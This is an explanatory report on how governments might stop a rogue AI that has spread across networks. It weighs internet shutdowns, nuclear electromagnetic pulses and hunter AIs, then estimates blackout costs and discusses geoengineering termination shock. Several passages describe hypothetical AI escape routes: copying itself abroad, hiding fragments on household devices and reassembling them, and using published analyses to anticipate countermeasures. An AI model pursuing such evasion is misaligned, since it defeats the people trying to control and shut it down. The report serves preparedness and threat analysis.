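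A shutdown that leaves 1% of machines connected is good enough for a government that wants to silence protesters, but it might fail against software that can copy itself, especially since the machines that stay connected tend to belong to telephone companies and the state. An AI that got into one of them would have a way out of the country and access to critical equipment.

Cutting a country off from the world also doesn't disconnect the machines inside it from each other. Iran has built a domestic network so that government and other critical services can continue during a shutdown. The January shutdown took down that network too, apparently because the authorities were in a hurry, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). A government facing a rogue AI could spare its people much of the harm of a shutdown by keeping a domestic network running, but any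 copies of the AI inside the country could use that network as well.

Closing the internet worldwide in this way would require nearly every government to cut off its own country at about the same time. That would be easiest in places like Egypt and Iran, but much of the world's computing is in countries with many carriers and cables. The closest American equivalent Vermeer mentions is making all US-based backbone carriers withdraw their routes, which might isolate the United States from the rest of the world. Americans would suffer much of the harm, and copies of the AI abroad could keep running.

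### A nuclear burst in space

If an AI's copies can't be cut off from each other, a government might try to destroy the machines they run on. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would do this by causing sudden voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. In 1962, the pulse from a US nuclear test called Starfish Prime, about 250 miles above the Pacific, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. Vermeer takes the idea seriously because few other measures would let one country affect electronics across a continent so quickly.

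The first part of the pulse is extremely brief and does the most damage to electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a wire one centimetre long could pick up 500 volts, which may be enough to ruin a small component. A slower part acts on very long conductors such as power lines and can badly damage the grid.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, which would cut those 500 volts to 50. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount, and many modern devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. The large computing sites that would be the main targets may be among the better-shielded buildings, so an attack could destroy a lot of unprotected household electronics while leaving many of the AI's servers working. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would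 do without setting one off.

Covering enough area is also a problem. One burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is weak over most of that area and exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The bursts couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them and nobody knows how long, so an AI that survived the first few would have some warning of the rest.

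According to Vermeer, a HEMP attack makes sense only if four conditions hold:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the equipment that the AI depends on.
2. Enough suitable weapons are available, along with the means to deliver them.
3. The attack hurts the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it hurts people's ability to survive and respond.
4. Other nuclear powers don't retaliate.

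HEMP could easily fail the third condition, which is the test for a self-harming countermeasure. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover, while the people fighting it would have lost much of their power, computers and communications. Those losses would last, because a government can't undo damage to electronics the way it can reconnect a network.

The fourth condition conflicts with the main reason for considering HEMP, which is that one country could use it quickly and alone. A series of American warheads exploding over other countries would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, since a real first strike might begin by disabling their electronics. The United States would have to warn them and convince them that the target was an AI, which would take time and cooperation.

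Experts also disagree about what a pulse would do to the power grid. The EMP Commission, a panel set up by the US Congress, warned in 2004 that an attack could cause failures to spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, that recovery could be long and difficult, and that many people might die if the power stayed off. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, predicted less damage in a 2019 study. It expected that a single burst could black out a region of several states, but not the whole country, and that few of the largest transformers would fail. As Vermeer notes, EPRI's experiments also showed that buildings and surge protectors can reduce the damage even in a very strong field.

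EPRI's members have an interest in the milder result, since they would have to pay for expensive protection if the Commission were right, but EPRI's study used laboratory tests of actual grid equipment. Neither body estimated the effect of 50 or 100 bursts, which would surely be much worse than one. Their disagreement doesn't help the case for HEMP. If EPRI is closer to the truth, a few bursts would cause regional blackouts, and large data centres would switch to their generators wherever these still worked. The attack might eventually deprive the AI of power if the Commission is closer, but only by causing the kind of catastrophe the attack was supposed to prevent.

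Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be viable. If officials know which sites the AI is using, they can cut the power to those sites, or even to a whole region, with less damage and less risk of nuclear retaliation than HEMP would cause. If they don't know, they would have to use HEMP over so much of the world that the second and fourth conditions would be very hard to meet.

### Sending AI after AI

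Vermeer finds the third measure the most promising of the options, although nobody has built it. It involves releasing AI programs that spread from machine to machine, as the rogue AI does, and interfere with it there. This would leave the power grid and the cables intact.

One version, which Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves, change as they spread, and crowd out the rogue AI by using up computing power, without having to delete it. They would need advanced hacking abilities to get into new machines, and they would have to adapt well enough to compete with the rogue AI, which Vermeer is not sure they could do. The owners of the affected machines would lose that computing power too. Ideally the vermin would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

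The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This would cause less disruption if it worked, but the hunter would have to beat an opponent that adapts and fights back. It would also have to remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to stay within strict limits or wait for human approval could lose to an AI without such restrictions, but removing them might turn the hunter into a second rogue AI.

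The rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power in small amounts from many machines, while its opponents could give the hunter entire data centres. If more computing power makes an AI sufficiently more capable, the hunter could win despite its restrictions. This seems plausible early in an emergency, but less so later, when the rogue AI might have taken over data centres or be earning enough money to rent them.

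Replies to this part of the paper have been sceptical. Vox compared the idea to the cane toads that Australia introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to control the beetles but killed many other animals, and they are still spreading. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but had even less faith in using AI to keep AI in check.

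Defenders already use AI in a more modest way. Hugging Face's AI tools helped it detect and reconstruct the July 2026 break-in, but they worked on the company's own systems, and people decided what to do with the results. A tool like that doesn't need to break into anything, so it is much easier to control than an AI that hunts a rogue AI from machine to machine. But it only works on machines whose owners have agreed to run it, and a rogue AI would have good reason to prefer machines without it.

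### Getting rid of the last copy

Gruetzemacher and Vermeer disagree about when to use AI tools to attack a rogue AI. Vermeer sketches a strategy that starts with these tools, then shuts down the internet to limit what remains, and uses a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and use the tools afterwards, because they can't immediately cut it off from the networks and computers it needs.

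Gruetzemacher's order seems better if the AI spreads further every hour, but a thorough internet shutdown would also keep a hunter/killer AI from reaching the infected machines. Technicians would then have to carry the hunter/killer AI from site to site, or the authorities would have to reopen some connections for it and hope that the rogue AI didn't use them.

This clean-up may be the hardest part of the response. If even one copy survives and people reconnect the machines, the AI could spread again, this time knowing how they tried to stop it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that prepares for this by hiding pieces of itself on many household devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending and then reassembles the pieces. The reassembled AI would work, though it might run very slowly. An AI would need to break into a great many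 devices beforehand to do this, so only a very capable system would pose this threat.

Officials would therefore struggle to decide when to turn the internet back on. They could count the copies they had removed, but they couldn't easily show that none were left, because they would see no activity whether the AI was hiding or gone. The pressure to reconnect would grow every day. Egypt's government gave in after five days, and even Iran's, which had spent years preparing for shutdowns, began to restore access after three months.

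Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. People could restore power but keep the networks off until they had replaced the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening its existence.

### How much the RAND paper settles

Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread worldwide, even if the threat were obvious and governments were willing to accept great harm. Countries should plan and coordinate beforehand, because hasty measures by a single country are dangerous and likely to fall short. Since no good remedy exists, it is essential to prevent the situation.

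The first conclusion covers only measures with global reach that the United States could carry out by itself, and Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. It leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it. Vermeer also set aside microwave weapons and physical attacks on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to use on a global scale. The paper therefore gives good reasons to doubt that one country could stop such an AI with a single drastic act, but it doesn't rule out that many countries could do so with thousands of smaller ones.

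*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that running on many machines doesn't make a system inherently uncontrollable. Stopping one copy achieves little if the others don't depend on it. But barriers between networks, monitoring, and shutdown procedures agreed between several organisations can work if they cover everything the system is doing. This is an argument in principle, and nobody has tried these measures against an AI that was resisting. The argument fits Vermeer's second conclusion, since most of these measures have to be in place before the emergency.

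The paper's pessimistic conclusion also depends on how capable the AI is. Shutting down routing or the name system fails mainly because a very clever AI could find a way around it, which a less clever one might not. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly modest agents that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. Some of these might stop working properly if the name system failed, as much ordinary software would. But the swarm would be hard to eliminate because of its numbers. As long as each agent did only limited damage, few governments would see enough justification to close the internet, even though doing so would work better against these agents than against a more capable AI.

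Vermeer told Vox that an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is unlikely, but that a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. If an AI did spread around the world with hostile aims, Vermeer said, "we have only bad options left to us." Vox added that an AI would probably know this too. It could read the same published analyses and work out which measures governments would hesitate to use.

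The best time to stop a dangerous AI would be before it spreads. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has begun to act independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. The developer or a data centre operator may then be able to end the emergency without any of RAND's three measures. Some companies are now trying to automate their response so that it is faster than their staff could be. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and Axios reported that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring the reasoning of others for signs of trouble. That might save hours or days, but only while the model is still on machines that OpenAI controls.

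## What would a blackout or internet shutdown cost?

No government has blacked out a region or shut down its internet to stop an AI, so estimates of the collateral harm come from accidents, storms and political shutdowns. Blackouts of a day or so have killed dozens or hundreds of people, and a blackout of several days during a freeze killed more. The measured harm from national internet shutdowns is mostly lost income and jobs. These figures are rough because official lists miss many deaths and the financial estimates depend on simple assumptions.

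### Three large blackouts

On August 14, 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell 0.7% that August.

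In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell estimated how many people the August 2003 blackout killed in New York City. They modelled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for the weather, the season, the day of the week and long-term trends, and compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected for those days. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%, which amounts to about 90 more deaths than expected. The figure for accidents is very uncertain (28% to 287%) because the blackout lasted only two days. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout probably didn't just kill people who would have died within a few days anyway.

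Many of the causes were mundane. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that researchers suspected that frail people had to climb stairs because the lifts had stopped, that ambulances took longer to arrive, and that pharmacies were closed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* notes that rescuers had to free people from lifts 800 times.

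The Texas outages of February 2021 are the closest precedent for a deliberate blackout, because officials ordered them. A winter storm had disabled power stations, and the grid operator cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the grid. *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, from the federal energy regulator FERC, calls this the largest such cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The operator had intended to rotate the cuts to keep each outage short. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. A state committee later began mapping which parts of the gas system the power stations depend on, NBC DFW reported.

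Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the storm. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that 161 people died of hypothermia, most of them aged 60 or older, and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they could not get dialysis or oxygen. According to The Texas Tribune (2022), officials found these deaths through death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports that they verified. This method can easily miss a fatal heart attack in a cold house if nobody connects it to the storm.

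Ariel Karlinsky, a researcher who studies excess deaths, put the death toll of the 2021 Texas blackout at 814, more than three times the official count. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reported that he found no similar excess in neighbouring states where the weather was bad but the power stayed on. That comparison suggests the outages caused most of the deaths, though the states differed in other ways. The financial loss is less clear, because the San Antonio Current's figure of $195 billion covers the whole storm and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

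Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, in mild weather. Most power was back in about ten hours, but the last of the region's nearly 60 million people waited around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to fast rises in voltage that made generators disconnect one after another. Voltage also rose when data centres in Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid in July 2026, though that grid stayed up.

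Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal from the 2025 Iberian blackout, and two studies have looked for others. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitor and found 147 more deaths than expected over three days. The plausible range ran from 35 fewer to 330 more, so chance could explain the result. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a more detailed model, trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024, to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over account for more than half of them. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

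Excess deaths in Spain are no longer distinguishable from chance when measured over the whole week. This may be because some very frail people died only a few days early, though the extra days also make the estimate noisier. Still, the estimate for the first three days is more than 20 times the official count, so a government that relied on confirmed deaths might badly underestimate how many people a shutdown would kill.

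Estimates of Spain's financial loss from the blackout differ by a factor of four. The main business lobby estimated 1.6 billion euros and warned that oil refineries might need a week or more to recover fully, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The government's upper limit was 800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate a loss of less than 400 million. Household spending fell 34% that day, but people made up more than half of the lost spending over the next two days. The bank's figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the blackout did not affect investment, exports or government spending.

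| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | About 50 million | Up to 4 days in parts of the US | About 90 excess deaths in New York City alone | $4–10 billion in the US |
| Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million | Up to 4 days | 246 official, 814 by an excess-death estimate | $195 billion for the whole storm, method not given |
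| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 50–60 million | About 10 hours, up to 17 in places | 8 confirmed, about 167 excess deaths in Spain | Under €0.4 billion to €1.6 billion in Spain |

### Restarting a dead grid

Restoring power can take much longer than cutting it. Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems they use to start generating. If the whole grid has lost power, engineers have to perform a black start, beginning with a few stations, often hydroelectric ones, that can start from their own batteries or diesel engines. Each of these energises a nearby line, supplies a small amount of demand, and then helps the next station to start. The engineers gradually enlarge these separate working islands and join them together. If they add too much demand at once, an island can collapse, and they have to start it again.

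Spain had help from its neighbours. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that a line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco 20 minutes after that. Several Spanish hydroelectric stations began black starts within the first hour, and by 3:30 p.m. eight electrical islands were running, according to Power Peak Digest. In Portugal, the two stations equipped for a black start failed at first and succeeded only at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m. A line from Spain then sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the blackout began.

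Texas would have had less help, because its grid has few connections to other states. In 2021 the grid came within minutes of an uncontrolled collapse, which officials later said could have caused an outage lasting weeks or months.

A government that disconnects one region in an orderly way doesn't need a black start, because the rest of the grid is still running and can supply power when the region is reconnected. A government that shuts down a whole national grid may need one, and its neighbours couldn't help if they had shut theirs down too. Engineers at different sites have to talk to each other during a black start, so also cutting the internet and phone networks would slow recovery. If the AI had got into the control systems, the engineers might have to check them before relying on them.

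### Why longer blackouts are worse

The harm from a blackout probably grows faster than its length. Many essential services can run for a while on stored power, fuel or supplies, which delays much of the damage. Once these reserves run out, services that depend on each other start to fail together.

The 2003 blackout in New York immediately stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that deliver drinking water in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. A blackout also soon endangers people who rely on electrical medical equipment at home. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include such a person, and nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods.

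Other failures take hours or days. Phone masts lose service as their batteries run down. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and the depots and filling stations that supply it need electricity for their pumps. Waterworks need power and regular deliveries of chemicals. After a few days, a hospital might be short of diesel, clean water and staff at the same time, and its managers might be unable to phone for help. Dialysis patients who can safely miss one session may die if they miss several.

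The statistics support part of this argument. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma, residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that didn't. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, found that longer outages led to more hospital admissions. But it found no length at which the danger suddenly began, and even one-hour outages were associated with more admissions.

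That study provides little evidence about a national blackout lasting weeks, because in an ordinary local outage people can drive to a town that still has power, and fuel trucks keep running. The argument that harm accelerates as a blackout continues therefore depends more on how these services work than on death counts. The same reasoning applies to the economy. Spanish shoppers could make up a lost Monday on Tuesday and Wednesday, but a small firm with no income for two months may close for good.

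### What Iran's internet shutdown cost

Iran's second internet shutdown of 2026 lasted 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). Most estimates put direct losses at $20 million to $40 million a day, and total losses, including indirect ones, at about twice that.

ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) bases its estimate on Iran's economic output of about $371 billion a year, or $1,016 million a day, and on officials' estimate that the digital economy makes up about 4% of it.

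4% × $1,016 million = about $41 million a day

Over 88 days that comes to $3.6 billion, or roughly 1% of Iran's annual output.

Other estimates are similar. The communications ministry's figure for January converts to $32 million or $38 million a day, depending on the exchange rate. Fox News reported an estimate of $1.56 million an hour, or $37 million a day, from a calculator made by the monitoring group NetBlocks. An industry body's figure was lower, at just over $20 million a day (Şanlı, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*). Several of the estimates are based on the size of the digital economy and would share any error in it, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

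The formula assumes that a shutdown stops the whole digital economy. This makes the estimate too high, because some firms could still use Iran's domestic network or buy special access to the internet, and customers could postpone some purchases. The formula also leaves out the business lost by shops, publishers and exporters outside the digital economy, which makes the estimate too low. It doesn't separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the war going on at the same time.

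Estimates of the indirect losses are close to guesses. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and the total at $70 million to $80 million, apparently by assuming that indirect losses were about as large as direct ones. Even simple sums can be wrong. bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) quotes an industry official who put losses at $30 million to $35 million a day and about $1 billion in total, but that daily rate would have produced $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion over the 53 days up to then.

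Iran also tried to reduce the cost by reconnecting selected businesses. In RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, Mehdi Omidvar of the country's Guilds Chamber objected that a seller with internet access gains little if the customers are still offline. A government fighting a rogue AI would face the same problem if it kept only "essential" firms connected. Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small businesses that depend on the internet could lose their jobs. None of these estimates includes deaths, such as those of people who couldn't reach a doctor or hear a warning.

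A shutdown in the United States would be far more expensive. The US government put the digital economy at about 10% of national output in 2022. ASL19's formula would give a loss of about $8 billion a day in an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year. The true figure could be much higher, because much of the rest of the economy also needs the internet. Vermeer says a shutdown would disrupt many systems, including industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions, and warns of significant harm to people's well-being if nobody has prepared for it.

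A government may also cut the electricity because it cannot cut the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian deputy minister said that month that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A government fighting an AI that used satellite links might reason the same way, and the blackout would cause deaths as well as the financial losses of an internet shutdown.

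### The CrowdStrike failure

The largest sudden loss of computers so far happened while the power and the internet were working. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and many of them crashed and could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

The damage was out of proportion to that share, because airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres were among the customers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later detected disruption at about a third of the US hospitals they could check.

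CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time, which took days. An emergency command that disabled computers to stop an AI could also leave damage that takes days to repair, even if officials cancelled it within the hour.

CrowdStrike's software had deep access to millions of machines in order to protect them, so a single mistake could disable them. A hunter/killer AI sent after another AI would need similar access, and a mistake in it could do similar damage.

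### Would most Americans die in a year without power?

Some people who warn about electromagnetic attacks claim that up to 90% of Americans would die if the national grid were down for a year. If that were true, a long blackout would be worse than almost any threat it might be used to stop.

The number became prominent through a hearing in the US Congress in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After* and asked whether it was realistic that 90% of the population would be dead a year after an attack. William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, thought this was in the correct range because a basically rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. Others later repeated the figure as a finding of the Commission, but its 2004 report had given no such number.

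Graham was estimating how many people the country could feed with the technology of an earlier age, not how many would die in a blackout. Forecasting deaths would require knowing how fast engineers could restore part of the supply, how long food stocks would last under rationing, how many people could leave, and how much other countries would send. The claim assumes that repairs, rationing, evacuation and foreign aid would nearly all fail. It also assumes that the whole country would lose power and stay without it, which the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, does not expect from a single nuclear burst.

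Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, including deaths from the storm itself. That is about 0.09% of a population of about 3.3 million. The same rate in a country of 340 million people would mean roughly 300,000 deaths, while the 90% claim would mean about 300 million.

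A year-long national blackout could kill well over 300,000 people. Most Puerto Ricans got their power back long before the last customers did, and the mainland sent generators, fuel, food and repair crews. If the whole United States lost power, no unaffected part of the country could send help. But the 90% figure is a guess about the worst case, and nobody has produced a model that supports it. A deliberate power cut is also unlikely to last a year unless it physically damages equipment or the restart goes badly wrong.

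### A break-even test

A shutdown could kill thousands of people and still be the right decision if it prevented something much worse. A simple test is to compare the deaths it would prevent, on average, with the deaths it would cause. Acting is worthwhile only if

p × r × H > C

The chance that the threat is real is p, and r is how much the measure would lower the chance of disaster if it is. H is the number of people the disaster would kill. C is the collateral harm, which people suffer even if the alarm is false. A measure that fails the test is a self-harming countermeasure.

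Suppose a national blackout would kill 10,000 people, and a disaster would kill 10 million. Suppose also that if the threat is real, the blackout lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%, which saves one million lives on average (10% of 10 million). The blackout would therefore save more lives than it takes, on average, only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1%. If officials put that chance at 0.5%, they would expect the blackout to save 5,000 lives and kill 10,000 people.

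Ten thousand deaths is a reasonable figure for a national blackout in the United States, though the toll would depend heavily on the weather and how long the power was out. Spain had just under 4 excess deaths per million people, which would mean about 1,300 deaths among 340 million Americans. New York's rate in 2003 would mean about 3,800. Karlinsky's estimate for Texas would mean about 60,000 if 4.5 million people lost power there. Other accounts say it was 4.5 million homes and businesses, which would reduce the figure to less than half that.

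Financial losses also belong in C. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. The 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, which by that standard is equivalent to about 300 to 770 deaths, several times the number of excess deaths in New York.

The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Deaths from the measure (C) | Deaths in a disaster (H) | Fall in the chance of disaster (r) | Acting is worthwhile if p exceeds |
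|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 points | 1% |
| 60,000 | 10 million | 10 points | 6% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 point | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1 points | 100%, so never |
| 300 million | 8 billion | 10 points | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | Any number | Zero or less | Never |

The effectiveness of the measure, r, matters as much as the chance that the threat is real, but it is easier to overlook in an emergency. Many drastic measures may have a small r, because data centres have backup power and an AI that has spread abroad can keep running there. The value of r should also include only the reduction in risk beyond what less harmful measures would achieve. If isolating one building from the network would lower the chance of disaster by 9 percentage points and blacking out the whole region would lower it by 10, the blackout would cause extra deaths but lower the chance by only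 one more point.

Another alternative is to wait. If investigators could find out within an hour whether an alarm was real, waiting for their answer might save thousands of lives in a false alarm. But the delay could be disastrous if the AI was spreading quickly, so the value of waiting depends on how much the AI could do in that time.

A measure can even make a disaster more likely. Suppose a real rogue AI has a 50% chance of causing one, and a blackout raises that chance to 55% because it slows the AI only somewhat while taking away the computers and communications of the people fighting it. Then r is minus 5 percentage points. If the chance that the threat is real is 1%, the blackout causes an average of 5,000 deaths through the AI, on top of the 10,000 it causes directly.

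This could easily happen. Hugging Face, for example, needed working computers to investigate the July 2026 break-in. In Spain, the blackout interrupted death reports to the mortality monitor for a few days, so officials lost one way of seeing what was happening to the population. In these terms, Vermeer's worry that a nuclear pulse might hurt people more than the AI is a worry that r would be negative.

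### When the stakes seem unlimited

Very large values of H can make almost any measure pass the test. If a rogue AI might kill all eight billion people, the 10,000-death blackout passes when the chance that the threat is real is just above 1 in 80,000. Some philosophers also count everyone who might live in the future. If that makes H ten million billion, a chance of 1 in 100 billion is enough, and officials could cite almost any unexplained computer fault to justify a blackout.

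Philosophers call it fanaticism to accept a near-certain loss for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous gain. One reply is to ignore extremely small probabilities, as Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). But it is hard to decide where to draw the line, because a risk just above it could outweigh everything else, while one just below it would be ignored. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argued that rejecting fanaticism leads to conclusions at least as strange as accepting it does.

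A more practical reply is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. Officials facing a confusing alarm might be able to tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance, but they can't tell 1 in 80,000 from 1 in 8 million. With H at eight billion, those two numbers lead to opposite decisions. Anyone who wanted a country to harm itself could also exploit the formula, because a frightening enough story might set off a shutdown on little evidence. A rogue AI might do this too, if it expected to cope with the blackout better than people would.

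If officials followed the rule and ordered a blackout every time the chance of a real threat reached 1 in 80,000, they would order an average of about 80,000 blackouts for every real emergency. At 10,000 deaths each, those would kill 800 million people. Under the formula, this is acceptable because the one useful blackout is expected to save the same number. But no society could survive thousands of national blackouts with its hospitals, food supply and defences intact, so the death toll of each blackout would rise above 10,000.

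Large stakes also count against a measure that might backfire. If officials think a blackout is as likely to raise the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points as to lower it by 10, then r is zero on average, and no value of H can justify the blackout. If they think it is slightly more likely to do harm, a larger H strengthens the case against it. Someone who defends a blackout by citing the risk of human extinction must still show that it would probably help.

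None of these replies rules out drastic action in every case. If there were good evidence of a 10% chance that an AI was about to kill everyone, and a shutdown would reliably remove that risk, the test would allow the shutdown even if it killed up to 80 million people. In the cases that Gruetzemacher classes as impossible to bring back under control, even a shutdown that deadly might achieve nothing. For those cases, Gruetzemacher advises investing in resilience immediately, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack.

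## What happens when a system society relies on stops suddenly?

The harm from shutting down a system depends on how much people rely on it, and that reliance can grow for years before anybody notices. Climate researchers have studied an extreme case, the termination shock that would follow if large-scale solar geoengineering stopped suddenly. A sudden loss of AI could do harm in a similar way, but much of the damage would be more like that from an ordinary power cut.

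### Why hidden warming returns quickly

If emissions continue during geoengineering, greenhouse gases accumulate while the temperature stays flat, so the gap widens between the actual temperature and the one the gases would otherwise produce. When aircraft stop releasing particles, the temperature starts rising toward that higher level.

If solar geoengineering stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would not all return immediately. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that 92% of the reflective particles would remain after a month and that losing half of them would take over eight months. The oceans also warm slowly, so even if all the particles vanished at once, only about a quarter of the eventual warming would occur within a year.

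*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard experiment, which compared 11 climate models running the same scenario. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to cancel the heating. After 50 years they restored the sunlight and ran the models for another 20. When the dimming stopped, the dimmed world had warmed by 0.12°C on average and an undimmed one by 1.33°C, so the dimming had been offsetting about 1.2°C of warming.

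Temperatures then rose rapidly in all 11 models. In the first decade, they rose 4.1 times as fast as in simulations without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7 times. Global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. Land and high latitudes consistently warmed fastest, but the models differed in where rainfall changed and whether plants grew more slowly. Jones and colleagues stress that the scenario is idealised and doesn't forecast any real programme.

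In their results, the gap between the two worlds shrank on average to 37% of its original size in 6.3 years. If geoengineering had hidden 1°C of warming and the gap kept closing at that rate, the share of that warming that had returned after t years would be 1 − e^(−t/6.3).

| Years after the stop | Hidden warming that has returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15°C |
| 5 | 0.55°C |
| 10 | 0.80°C |
| 20 | 0.96°C |

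Greenhouse gases now warm the planet by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. If that continued after the stop, total warming in the first decade would be about 1.05°C, roughly four times today's rate. With real particles, the warming would start some months later, because they fall out of the air gradually, whereas the modellers restored the sunlight all at once.

### Larger shocks and newer models

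The size of the shock depends mainly on how much warming the particles were offsetting. In an early and influential 2007 simulation by Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira, emissions kept rising while geoengineering returned the planet to its pre-industrial temperature. When the system failed, the planet warmed 20 times faster than it was warming at the time, according to Mongabay's *Geoengineering Earth’s climate could stop global warming but carries big risks* (2007). Plants and soils added to the warming by quickly releasing the extra carbon they had stored while the planet was artificially cool.

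Other simulations gave lower but still very high rates of warming. Irvine et al. (2012) found warming up to five times as fast as in the fastest-warming decade of a world with no geoengineering and no cuts in emissions.

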